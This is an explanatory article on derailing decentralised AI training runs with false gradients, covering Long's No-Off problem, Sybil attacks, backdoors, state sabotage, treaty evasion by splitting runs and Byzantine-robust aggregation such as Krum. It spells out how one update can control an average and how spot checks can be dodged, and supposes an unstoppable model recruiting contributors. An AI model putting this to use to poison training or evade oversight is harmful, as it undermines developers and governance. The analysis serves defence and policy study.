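# Model derailment attacks: stopping a decentralised training run with bad gradients

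## How strangers train one model together, and what a derailment attack is

In a model derailment attack, an attacker joins an AI training run that many independent parties share over the internet and sends false updates to keep the model from converging (settling at a low error). Long (2024) named the attack in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* while discussing how outsiders might halt a dangerous run.

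Decentralised runs are a small and recent part of AI development. The large companies train their models in data centres, where one operator controls every machine. In a decentralised run, the machines belong to people who may never have met, and who may have joined for money, out of curiosity or to do harm. A contributor is any party that supplies computation to the run. Contributors who follow the rules are honest, and those who try to spoil the run are attackers. What an attacker can do depends on what contributors send to one another.

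### The gradient step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, together with a fixed recipe for turning a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). At each training step the computer takes a batch of text, runs the model on it and measures how wrong the predictions were. This measure is the loss. The computer then works out the gradient, a vector with one entry for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss:

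new parameters = old parameters − α × gradient

The small number α is the learning rate. Suppose a model had a single parameter *w* and its loss were (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 5 the gradient is 4, and with α = 0.1 the step takes *w* to 4.6, closer to the best value of 3. If someone reported the gradient as −4, the step would take *w* to 5.4, away from 3, and the −4 would not look odd.

Real runs repeat the step many times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the count at about 235,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Each gradient also depends on the batch of text used to calculate it, so two honest machines with different batches get different gradients that are both correct. To get a correct answer to compare with a stranger's gradient, a checker would have to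 repeat the calculation on the same text.

### Averaging over many contributors

One machine is far too slow for a large model, so developers divide the text among many. The simplest way is data parallelism, in which every contributor holds a complete copy of the model. Each one computes a gradient on its own batch, the contributors exchange their results, and all of them apply the same average:

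g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

All copies of the model are then identical when the next step starts. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the contributors' updates into one. The simplest is a plain average, which gives a false gradient the same weight as an honest one.

This exchange is quick inside a data centre but impractically slow over home internet connections, at least in this form. Epoch AI calculates that at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, contributors would need about eight days to exchange a single update of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and about 5,000 years for the whole run.

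The remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each contributor takes the current shared model and trains its own copy alone for many steps. It then works out how far its copy has moved in total. This total change is the pseudo-gradient, and the contributor sends it in place of all the single gradients. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, write the calculation for their own run, which produced a model with 72 billion parameters, in a form that comes down to this if one leaves out compression:

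Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

new θ = θ − α × (average of all the Δᵣ)

Here θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round and θᵣ for contributor *r*'s parameters after its local steps. The pseudo-gradient is start minus finish so that subtracting it, as with an ordinary gradient, moves the shared model towards the contributors' updated copies. With α = 1, the setting for most of the Covenant-72B run, the new shared model is the average of the contributors' models.

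The DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters from the company Prime Intellect, used 100, and its contributors worked alone for about 38 minutes before spending seven minutes on the exchange. Covenant-72B used 30. Contributors can also compress what they send by rounding the numbers coarsely and holding back the small ones until later. In Covenant-72B, this shrank each update more than 146-fold. Both methods make training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one contributor to eight under DiLoCo has about the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5, and its naive extrapolation to 10,000 contributors gives a factor of six.

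Local steps also make the work harder to check. Each of Covenant-72B's 30 local steps used 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one pseudo-gradient came from training on nearly 12 million tokens of text. To be sure of it, a checker would have to redo all 30 steps. A false pseudo-gradient also replaces 30 steps of honest work, compared with one step for a false gradient.

### Splitting the model itself

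Data parallelism requires powerful hardware because each contributor has to hold the entire model. The organisers of Covenant-72B expected every contributor to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Pipeline parallelism requires less of each contributor because the model's layers work in sequence and each contributor holds only some of them. The holder of the early layers processes a batch and passes its intermediate output, the activations, to the holder of the next layers, and so on to the end. Gradients then travel back along the same chain.

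Snewin describes a working system of this kind in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. It combines the two arrangements, with several contributors holding the same group of layers and averaging their gradients among themselves. Activations are slow to send because they are large. In Snewin's example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters, sending them from one contributor to the next takes about five seconds over a 100-megabit connection, and the system became practical only with a method that compresses them about a hundredfold. An attacker in a pipeline can falsify activations as well as gradients, and a false activation corrupts the input of every later contributor.

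### Who may join, and what they may send

Writers on AI policy often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose separate definitions. Distributed training spreads a run over several distant data centres under one coordinator, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Decentralised training draws on computing power from a community, with no central coordinator. By their account, no training protocol had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, so the second definition is more an ideal than a description of existing systems.

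The risk of derailment depends more on who can join a run than on how centrally it is controlled. A whitelisted run admits only contributors the organisers have approved, while a permissionless run lets anyone join. INTELLECT-1 was whitelisted. Covenant-72B was permissionless, though a validator, a party that checks other contributors' work, still chose which updates counted in each round. An attacker can simply sign up for a permissionless run, but to get into a whitelisted one they must first deceive the organisers or take over an approved contributor's machine.

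Computer scientists call a contributor Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether through malice or a fault. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The definition deliberately assumes the worst, so a defence that holds against Byzantine contributors holds against both a clever saboteur and a broken memory chip. Long notes that ordinary network and hardware failures become common at large scale and can derail an entire run even with no attacker present.

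Defences of this kind nearly always tolerate only a limited number of Byzantine contributors. The relevant measure is the attacker's share, the fraction of the updates in one aggregation round that the attacker controls. Long cites a decentralised method by Sadegh Farhadkhani and colleagues whose guarantee holds only up to 9.09 percent, or one contributor in eleven. In a round of 20 updates, an attacker could control one (5 percent) without exceeding that limit, but not two (10 percent).

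An attacker may be able to gain influence easily by posing as many contributors, which is called a Sybil attack. Creating a new identity online can take as little as a new cryptographic key, and the attacker can make up false updates without doing the training computation. The number of contributors is therefore a poor guide to how many separate people are behind them. Whitelisting deals with this by checking who the applicants are. A permissionless run has to make influence harder to gain in other ways, such as demanding money up front or counting only updates that pass a test of usefulness. How well it does so largely determines the resources a derailment attack would require.

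### Sabotage, free-riding and backdoors

People send false updates for other reasons too, and the defences differ accordingly.

Free-riding means sending false work to collect a reward. Many decentralised runs pay their contributors in some form, and honest gradients take expensive hardware and electricity to compute. Snewin gives the obvious shortcut, which is to send random numbers. This can slow the training or do worse damage, but the harm is a side effect. A free-rider is happy for the run to succeed, especially if the reward is a stake in the finished model, and stops once cheating pays less than honest work. An attacker who wants to derail the run may send the same random numbers and accept a financial loss, so penalties that deter free-riders may only make the attack more expensive.

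An attacker who plants a backdoor needs the run to go well. The model trains and performs normally, but it also learns a hidden behaviour that appears under conditions the attacker chose. The loss shows little sign of this, and the organisers may publish the model without suspecting anything. Long argues that decentralised training removes the danger of such poisoned models because the design, data and algorithms are all public. That seems too hopeful, because publishing the training procedure does not show that every contributor followed it. Long says in the same paper that no effective method yet exists for proving that a contributor to a frontier-scale run did its assigned computation.

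Derailment is the easiest of the three to notice, because it succeeds only if the model visibly fails to learn. The organisers will find out that something is wrong, probably soon, but they may not know which contributor is responsible or be able to keep that person from coming back under another name.

### How large these runs are

People usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forwards and four to compute the gradient. For Covenant-72B this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The table applies the same rule to the two whitelisted runs that Lidin and colleagues compare with their own. Consilience is a model from the company Nous Research.

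| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Entry | Operations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | whitelisted | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | whitelisted | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | permissionless | 4.8 × 10²³ |

In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues called their Covenant-72B run the largest of its kind so far, and these estimates support that claim. A larger run may have followed. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz, reported in April that the same network planned a trillion-parameter model for May, although it no longer had the team that built Covenant-72B.

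Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the computation used in the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while the largest runs of any kind were growing about five times a year. The decentralised runs were still much smaller. Epoch AI put the biggest completed ones at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will hold. It sees few technical obstacles but expects decentralised projects to have trouble gathering enough machines. It expects the present pace to last another three to six years, based on the size of earlier networks such as Folding@home (volunteers who simulated proteins) and Bitcoin.

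The gap may already be narrower than a thousandfold, depending on which models one compares. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Covenant-72B took about 200 times fewer operations to train than a model at that ceiling would, and at Epoch AI's growth rates that gap would close in a little under four years.

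There are two reasons for caution. First, "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment under the forum post. Second, Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, so a decentralised project without Anthropic's methods would need more computation to reach the same result.

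## The 2024 proposal to derail a dangerous run on purpose

Long proposes derailment in a few sentences near the end of a paper that mostly argues for decentralised training. He works at Pluralis Research, a company that develops such training, and wrote the paper for a 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The proposal responds to what he ranks as the most serious long-term risk of the approach, which is that nobody may be able to turn off a model once a paid network of strangers has trained it and is running it. He calls this the No-Off problem.

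### A model without an off switch

The networks Long has in mind go further than INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B. Contributors would earn a share in the model in proportion to the computation they supplied, and they could use the model or sell that right. They would also run the finished model together, each holding a piece of it, with spare copies of every piece elsewhere in the network. The shares have value only if nobody can extract a usable copy of the model, because otherwise someone would run it on an efficient central server and undercut the network. Long therefore requires that doing so take more computation than training a new model, though he leaves the technical design to later work.

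He thinks payment could make these networks enormous. Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as the 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw. Money can attract a lot of hardware, but not necessarily hardware that is any good for training. Bitcoin mining uses none of the arithmetic that training needs.

A few people can shut down a model in a company's data centre by cutting the power. A decentralised network keeps its model running as long as the remaining contributors still hold all its pieces, so nearly everyone would have to leave at about the same time to stop it. Each of them would give up income by leaving, and outsiders would have to turn down the same income by not joining. Long adds that a model able to influence people could recruit new contributors, even without self-awareness or agency.

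Present-day runs do not have this problem in full. Whoever operated Covenant-72B's validator, for instance, could have rejected every update.

### Paying to spoil the training

Long's emergency measure depends on a weakness in how networks check work. Ideally, each gradient would come with a proof that the contributor had computed it correctly. The proof would take little compute to produce or check, and would be much smaller than the gradient. One remaining obstacle is that the same layer, given the same data, produces slightly different outputs each time because of rounding and the order of additions.

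The fallback is to recompute only some of the updates and destroy the deposit of anyone caught cheating. Long calls this game-theoretic verification, since it ensures only that cheating is unprofitable. Suppose an honest update costs $10 to compute and validators recheck one in ten. If the deposit is above $100, the average loss from faking an update is more than the $10 saved. But saving $10 doesn't matter to an outsider who wants the run to fail. For a little over $10 per false update, on average, they can get nine out of ten past the validators, as long as they keep coming back under new names.

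Long says that a derailment attack would be "economically irrational under normal circumstances", but that outsiders who judged a large run dangerous could spend heavily on one to stop it. The attack would fail if the network could verify nearly all work at low cost, because the false gradients would not get through. Long thinks physical action, such as disrupting communication infrastructure, might then be the only option left.

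Long's reasoning is coherent, but he does not estimate how many false gradients would ruin a model or what they would cost. He also assumes that false gradients that escape the spot checks do lasting damage, but whether they do depends on the aggregation rule.

### What would keep running

The No-Off problem concerns a model that already works well enough to influence people, but derailment acts only on training. False gradients could keep such a model from improving, but could not stop it from answering requests, because running a finished model involves no gradients. To stop it from answering, outsiders would need a different attack, perhaps joining the network that serves the model and returning false activations.

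Derailment could therefore help only during training, when outsiders would have to predict that a model was going to be dangerous. This is hard to predict, and Long writes that it is unclear at what scale models gain the ability to solve particular tasks. In an open run, outsiders can at least base their prediction on the data and methods, which are public.

Saved checkpoints are another difficulty, because the contributors can return to a version from before the attack and resume training. The attacker has to be ready to attack again whenever they do. If the saved version is already dangerous, later gradients cannot change it.

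The contributors could also raise the deposit, check more updates or stop admitting newcomers. Refusing newcomers would defeat Long's method, which depends on rejoining. But then somebody has to decide who gets in, and a government can find that person and order them to stop. (Existing members could vote on admissions instead, though an attacker who had joined early would get a vote too.) So an attack that failed to ruin the model might still be useful if it pushed an open network into putting someone in charge.

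### Who else might do it

Long leaves the decision to unnamed "external actors", but the method doesn't require them to be right about the danger or to care about it. A rival developer could derail a run to protect its lead, and a hostile state could do it to keep another country from getting the model. Someone who had bet against the network's shares could make money from it. Long's point about irrationality therefore holds only for attackers with nothing to gain from the run's failure.

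This conflicts with one of Long's hopes for decentralised training, that smaller countries could contribute to shared models they could never afford alone. A larger state with its own data centres could derail such a run and lose little. It might not even need new hardware because, as Long points out, the owners of centralised clusters can use them in decentralised runs whenever they like.

The contributors would also struggle to tell whether false gradients came from a public authority or a vandal, because they look the same whoever sends them. If contributors mistake an emergency stop for vandalism, they will probably restart the run. The authority could announce what it was doing, but it would then need a way to persuade or compel them not to restart it, and an authority that could do that might not need to send false gradients.

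### Robust runs are harder to stop

Long lists Byzantine tolerance among five properties that large-scale decentralised training should have, but later in the paper he relies on disruption as an emergency measure.

Whether a network can keep out vandals and still let a government derail a dangerous run depends on the kind of defence. A rule that holds only up to a certain attacker's share keeps out a vandal with a few machines, but a government that can pay for a larger share may still get through. Threshold defences like this might therefore let only the very rich stop a run. A nearly perfect check on every update that takes little compute would remove even that option, because it would reject false work however much of it the attacker sent.

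It is hard to see who would choose to stop halfway, because contributors want to protect their investment and a better check against free-riders is usually a better check against saboteurs too. Long's own company is now working on defences. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), which Long co-authored, uses trusted verifier nodes to detect and ban contributors who mount "training-interruption attacks". This is well short of the near-perfect verification he warned about, and the trusted nodes are a central point that someone could switch off.

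If verification did become that good, physical disruption would be a poor substitute. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and specialised AI tools as responses to a rogue AI spread around the world. According to a summary by the news site 112.ua, the internet's many cables and built-in redundancy could make disconnection practically impossible.

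Slowing a training run might be easier than cutting it off. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulates training over ordinary internet connections. In the simulation, the hardware for a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $31 million at 100 megabits per second and $2.8 billion at 10. But Rahman doubts that governments could impose such low speeds, because anyone with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at a site can pay for a better connection, and limiting everyone's speed would be an extreme burden on the public.

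### Why Long still favours decentralised training

Despite the No-Off problem, Long concludes that decentralised training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. His main concern is that a few companies control the present system. If most students learn from AI tutors built on two or three models, those models will shape how students see the world, and outsiders won't know how the companies designed them. The companies also have reason to cut corners on safety because each fears falling behind. Long expects this pressure to ease once pooled computation exceeds what any single company has, because cooperating would then produce better models than competing.

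That condition is a long way off because decentralised runs are still so small. Even if it were met, the race might not end, as rival networks could compete for contributors.

His argument about misuse is more persuasive. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download them and train the safeguards away. Nobody could do this privately with a model that cannot leave its network, and many contributors would have to agree to any change. Such a model would also be easier to get rid of in one respect, because no outside copies would remain if the network did break up.

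Kryś and colleagues, by contrast, argue that although people can copy an open-weight model freely, running one for many users still takes specialised chips, mostly in data centres that a government can find. A true peer-to-peer network might have no such point of intervention. Weighing these risks is a matter of judgement, and Long does not quantify them. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, since Kryś and colleagues list Pluralis among the start-ups in the field, with $7.6 million in venture funding.

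### Sabotage between states

Long's derailment proposal seems to have had little influence on policy work. Kryś and colleagues cite the No-Off problem as having no clear solution and do not take up his emergency measure. A similar idea, that states might sabotage one another's AI projects, has drawn more debate.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to disable any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and the methods they describe include corrupting a rival's weights and gradients. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out a ladder of escalation for this kind of standoff, from cyberattacks and model poisoning up to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

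MAIM's supporters face the same conflict between robustness and stoppability, and they favour stoppability. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) advise states against protecting their projects from sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage anyway, deterrence could depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. Long's argument similarly ends with physical force as the last resort.

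The critics mostly doubt that states could use sabotage well. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious line at which a rival should act. A damaged project can move its training elsewhere, and decentralised training gives an attacker fewer buildings to hit. Sabotage could also start a war, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states may misjudge each other's progress and attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and that decentralised development makes such mistakes more likely.

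Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that deterrence does not require the victim to know who attacked, because the prospect of losing the project is enough. That argument would apply to an anonymous derailment attack. But they also want early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, and a stream of bad gradients from unknown accounts would be a very unclear signal.

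The objection about buildings is weaker against derailment. A permissionless run may have no central site to bomb, but it accepts updates from strangers, so an attacker can join and submit bad gradients. A secret military project would have a site to attack, but outsiders couldn't join its training run.

### Preventing the run instead

Another approach is to stop dangerous runs from starting. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty that would halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely. According to Rahman, who also works at MIRI, the treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

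Rahman's simulator shows how a developer might get around this by spreading a run over many small clusters, each below the limit. Two clusters costing $1.6 million could pass 10²⁴ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 4,700 clusters and $3.8 billion, and the resulting model would be only as good as one from an efficient central run about a fifth the size. These larger figures are rough, because Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated far beyond them.

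To narrow the gap, MIRI now wants the treaty to also require owners to register clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Rahman calculates that an evader would then need about five times as many clusters, and that the cost of a 10²⁵-operation model would rise by roughly half. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the research, says the cost would nearly double.

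Rahman also recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. A run with thousands of sites needs many technicians, and any of them could report it, but whistleblower schemes work much less well against states. Monitoring internet traffic hardly works against anyone, because training traffic is encrypted and easy to disguise. Inspectors would have to coordinate their visits to suspected sites, since newer training methods carry on when a few sites disappear.

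Not everyone thinks tracking would be so hard. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, told Transformer in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier models, so there are few to watch. The article also argues that linking small sites would take large, visible fibre-optic projects. Covenant-72B weakens the argument about cables because it trained over the internet with heavily compressed updates, but the argument about ownership still applies at the multi-billion-dollar end of Rahman's estimates.

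The evader in Rahman's scenario is a single developer who owns all the hardware and hides it, so outsiders could not join the run to derail it. An open network has to advertise for contributors, and the authorities can see those advertisements. The proposed treaty would also have covered Covenant-72B, whose 4.8 × 10²³ operations fall in the monitored range. Its organisers expected each contributor to have eight B200s. By Rahman's figures for that generation of chip, these have the computing power of about 18 H100s, which is enough to require registration.

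## One false gradient against plain averaging, and the first robust rules

Long's derailment proposal assumes that false gradients do lasting damage once they get past the spot checks. He is right if the run combines its updates by plain averaging, and one attacker is then enough. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* and proposed Krum, an aggregation rule that tolerates a limited number of Byzantine contributors. They argued that Krum was the first proven rule for this kind of training. Their experiments, on spam filtering and handwritten digits, are now dated, but the proof about averaging holds for a run of any size.

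### How one contributor controls an average

A linear rule multiplies each contributor's update by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

The V's are the updates and the λ's are weights other than zero. In a plain average every weight is 1/n. Suppose contributor *n* wants the result to be some vector U. They send

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The honest terms cancel, which leaves F = U. This is the full proof in Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues' *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), an earlier version of the paper. Giving the attacker a smaller weight doesn't help, because they can send a larger vector to compensate. A weight of zero would help, but the organisers would have to know who the attacker was.

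For example, a model might have one parameter and five contributors. Four are honest and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which sum to 4.0. The attacker wants the average of all five values to be −2, so they send 5 × (−2) − 4.0 = −14. The parameter then moves the wrong way, and twice as far as the honest contributors alone would have moved it. The median of the same five values, the middle one when sorted, is 1.0.

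To hit an exact target, the attacker has to see the honest updates first. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker can, which is a generous assumption. But an attacker who only wants to derail the run can do so without seeing them. Sending −1,000 would drag the average to about −199.

### Krum

An obvious fix is to replace averaging with a rule that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against one attacker but fails against two. The first attacker sends an extreme update, which drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The second sends exactly that average. The rule then picks the second attacker's update, because the average of a set of points always has the smallest sum of squared distances to them.

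Krum scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours and ignores the updates farther away. With n contributors, of whom up to f may be attackers, the score is the sum of the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The run then uses the update with the lowest score as its step. In the example below, n is 7 and f is 2, so each score counts three neighbours.

| Update | Sender | Squared distances to all others | Krum score |
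|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | honest | 4,462 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 (three contributors) | honest | 4,477 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | honest | 4,492 | 0.03 |
| −10 | second attacker | 3,630 | 361 |
| −65 | first attacker | 24,805 | 11,724 |

The simple rule picks −10, while Krum picks 1.0.

The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. There are then too few other false updates to fill a false update's list of neighbours, so its score must include distances to some honest ones. Attackers also can't raise an honest update's score without limit. Each honest update has f + 1 others outside its list, and at most f of them are false, so at least one honest update lies farther away than everything on the list. The spread of the honest updates therefore limits how large their scores can be, and to win, a false update has to lie about as close to the honest updates as they lie to each other.

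Blanchard and colleagues guarantee that the gradient Krum chooses points, on average, within 90 degrees of the true gradient, so a small enough step lowers the loss. This holds only if the honest gradients are accurate. By their formula, with 20 contributors and six attackers, the typical error of an honest gradient must be less than about a fourteenth of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the error, but the true gradient shrinks as training nears a minimum, so at some point the condition fails. Attackers can then disguise false gradients as ordinary noise, and later attacks on robust rules did so.

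Krum also wastes a lot of work. In a round of 20 updates, it uses one and discards 19, most of them honest, so it loses the benefit of averaging out the noise. The comparisons take little compute. For 20 updates of Covenant-72B's size, the 190 pairwise distances would take roughly 4 × 10¹³ operations, while one contributor's training in a single round took about 5 × 10¹⁸.

Multi-Krum, a variant that the same researchers proposed, averages the m updates with the lowest scores. It is the same as Krum when m = 1 and plain averaging when m = n. Usually m is set to n − f, the number of contributors expected to be honest. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) proved in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* that a related rule, Multi-Bulyan, learns at (n − f)/n of the speed of averaging, which is four fifths when four of 20 contributors are attackers.

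### The median and the trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the contributors' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean removes a fixed fraction β of the values from each end and averages the rest. Removing one value from each end of the five above (−14 and 1.1) leaves three values with a mean of 0.97.

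Both rules rely on an honest majority. If more than half the values are honest, the median lies between two honest ones, however extreme the false values are. The trimmed mean is similarly protected if β is at least the attacker's share, because every false value that remains after trimming lies between honest values.

For the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues showed that the error in the finished model is at most of the order of

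α/√s + 1/√(sn)

where α is the attacker's share, s the number of data points each contributor holds and n the number of contributors. The median adds a term of 1/s, which matters only when contributors hold little data. They also proved that no rule can do better than the formula, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The second term shrinks as more contributors join. The first does not, unless the newcomers are honest and so reduce the attacker's share. With 100 contributors the two terms are equal at a share of 10 percent, so below that the attacker adds less error than the shortage of data does.

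These results are strongest for bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point. A language model's loss doesn't have that shape, and for losses like it Yin and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, though the model at that point may not be a good one.

According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of both coordinate-wise rules also grows with the square root of the number of parameters under weaker assumptions about the honest gradients. It also reports that the best possible rules avoid this growth. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the square root is about 268,000. Real gradients are unlikely to be anywhere near the worst case, but such a loose guarantee is of little use to an organiser.

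### What the early experiments found

Blanchard and colleagues describe their tests most fully in a patent application, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (2020). In the first test, 20 contributors trained a small neural network to recognise spam. A third of them were attackers who sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 200. The network never converged under plain averaging, but under Krum its error fell as if there had been no attackers.

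In the second attack, the attackers used the whole dataset to compute a very accurate gradient, then reversed it and scaled it up. The tasks were spam filtering and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 45 percent of the contributors were attackers. Averaging failed again. Krum's error after 500 rounds depended on the batch size. Once each honest contributor used 20 examples per batch, Krum under attack was as accurate as averaging without one. If this test also had 20 contributors, nine were attackers, one more than the 2017 proof allows. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) has since supplied a proof that holds whenever fewer than half the contributors are attackers, which covers nine out of 20.

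Without attackers, training with Krum was slower than with averaging, while training with Multi-Krum was about as fast. When a third of the contributors sent random numbers, Multi-Krum beat every other rule in the comparison.

Reviewers were divided on *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), according to NIPS's review page. One objected that Krum did far worse than averaging when no machines were hostile and helped only when a third of them were, which seemed an unrealistic failure rate. That objection is reasonable for a company's own machines but weaker for a permissionless run, which is open to Sybil attacks. Another reviewer noted that 500 rounds, even with batches of 100, cover less than one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images, so the tests give little evidence about the end of training. Both criticised the small datasets.

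Yin and colleagues tried a gentler attack, in which the attackers computed real gradients from mislabelled digits, with every 0 marked as a 9, every 1 as an 8 and so on, so their updates were of ordinary size. The figures are the percentages of test images that the trained models classified correctly.

| Model | Attackers | Average, no attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
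| Logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) | 2 of 40 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Small convolutional network | 1 of 10 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

Even under plain averaging, this attack made the models worse without ruining them. One contributor can destroy an average, but only by sending something much further from the true gradient than a gradient computed on bad labels. The convolutional network also lost nearly seven points under the median. Yin and colleagues don't report a median run without attackers, so it is hard to tell how much of that loss came from the attack and how much from the rule.

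They also tested an extreme form of infrequent exchange, in which ten contributors trained alone to the end and combined their finished models once. When one attacker trained on random labels, averaging the models gave 83.7 percent accuracy and taking the median gave 89.0, compared with 91.8 for averaging without an attacker. This is some evidence that the median can also work after long local training, though the models were again simple linear classifiers and the proof covers only quadratic losses.

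### Why half is the limit

Suppose ten contributors send updates for one parameter, five of them −1 and five of them +1. The rule should return something near −1 if the first five are honest, and something near +1 if the other five are. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so the rule has to give the same answer, which is badly wrong in at least one of them. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) uses this symmetry to prove that no guarantee is possible once attackers make up at least half the contributors.

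If an attacker controls more than half of the values, the robust rules work in the attacker's favour. With six of ten values, for example, the attacker can set the median to any number by sending it six times, and the rule then treats the four honest values as outliers.

The argument applies only to rules that use nothing but the updates. A validator with its own text could test which group's update lowers the loss, and one that recomputed an update could tell which group was lying. The limit also applies to the share of updates, not of people, so in a run with 20 honest contributors, a single attacker with 20 accounts reaches one half.

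A smaller share of attackers is enough when the honest contributors disagree. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives the limit as 1/(B² + 2), where B measures how much the honest gradients differ from one another relative to the size of their average. The limit is one half when B = 0 and one third when B = 1. In an experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), each of ten honest contributors held images of a different digit, and the attackers sent gradients with the sign reversed. Training broke down before the attackers' share reached a quarter, so it took no more than three attackers.

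A shared language-model run can avoid much of this problem by handing out text at random from one pool, so that honest updates resemble each other. The run would be easier to derail if contributors used their own private data.

### Where the theory stands in 2026

Multi-Krum had no proof of robustness until February 2026, nine years after its invention, although practitioners preferred it to Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. They measure a rule by its robustness coefficient, which is the largest possible value of

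(squared distance from the rule's output to the honest average) / (mean squared distance of the honest updates from that average)

With a coefficient of 0.5, attackers can shift the result by a squared distance of up to half the honest updates' spread. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). This limit rises slowly at first, then steeply as attackers approach half of the updates. For 20 updates, it is 0.06 with one attacker, 0.5 with five and 4.5 with nine, and with ten no finite coefficient is possible.

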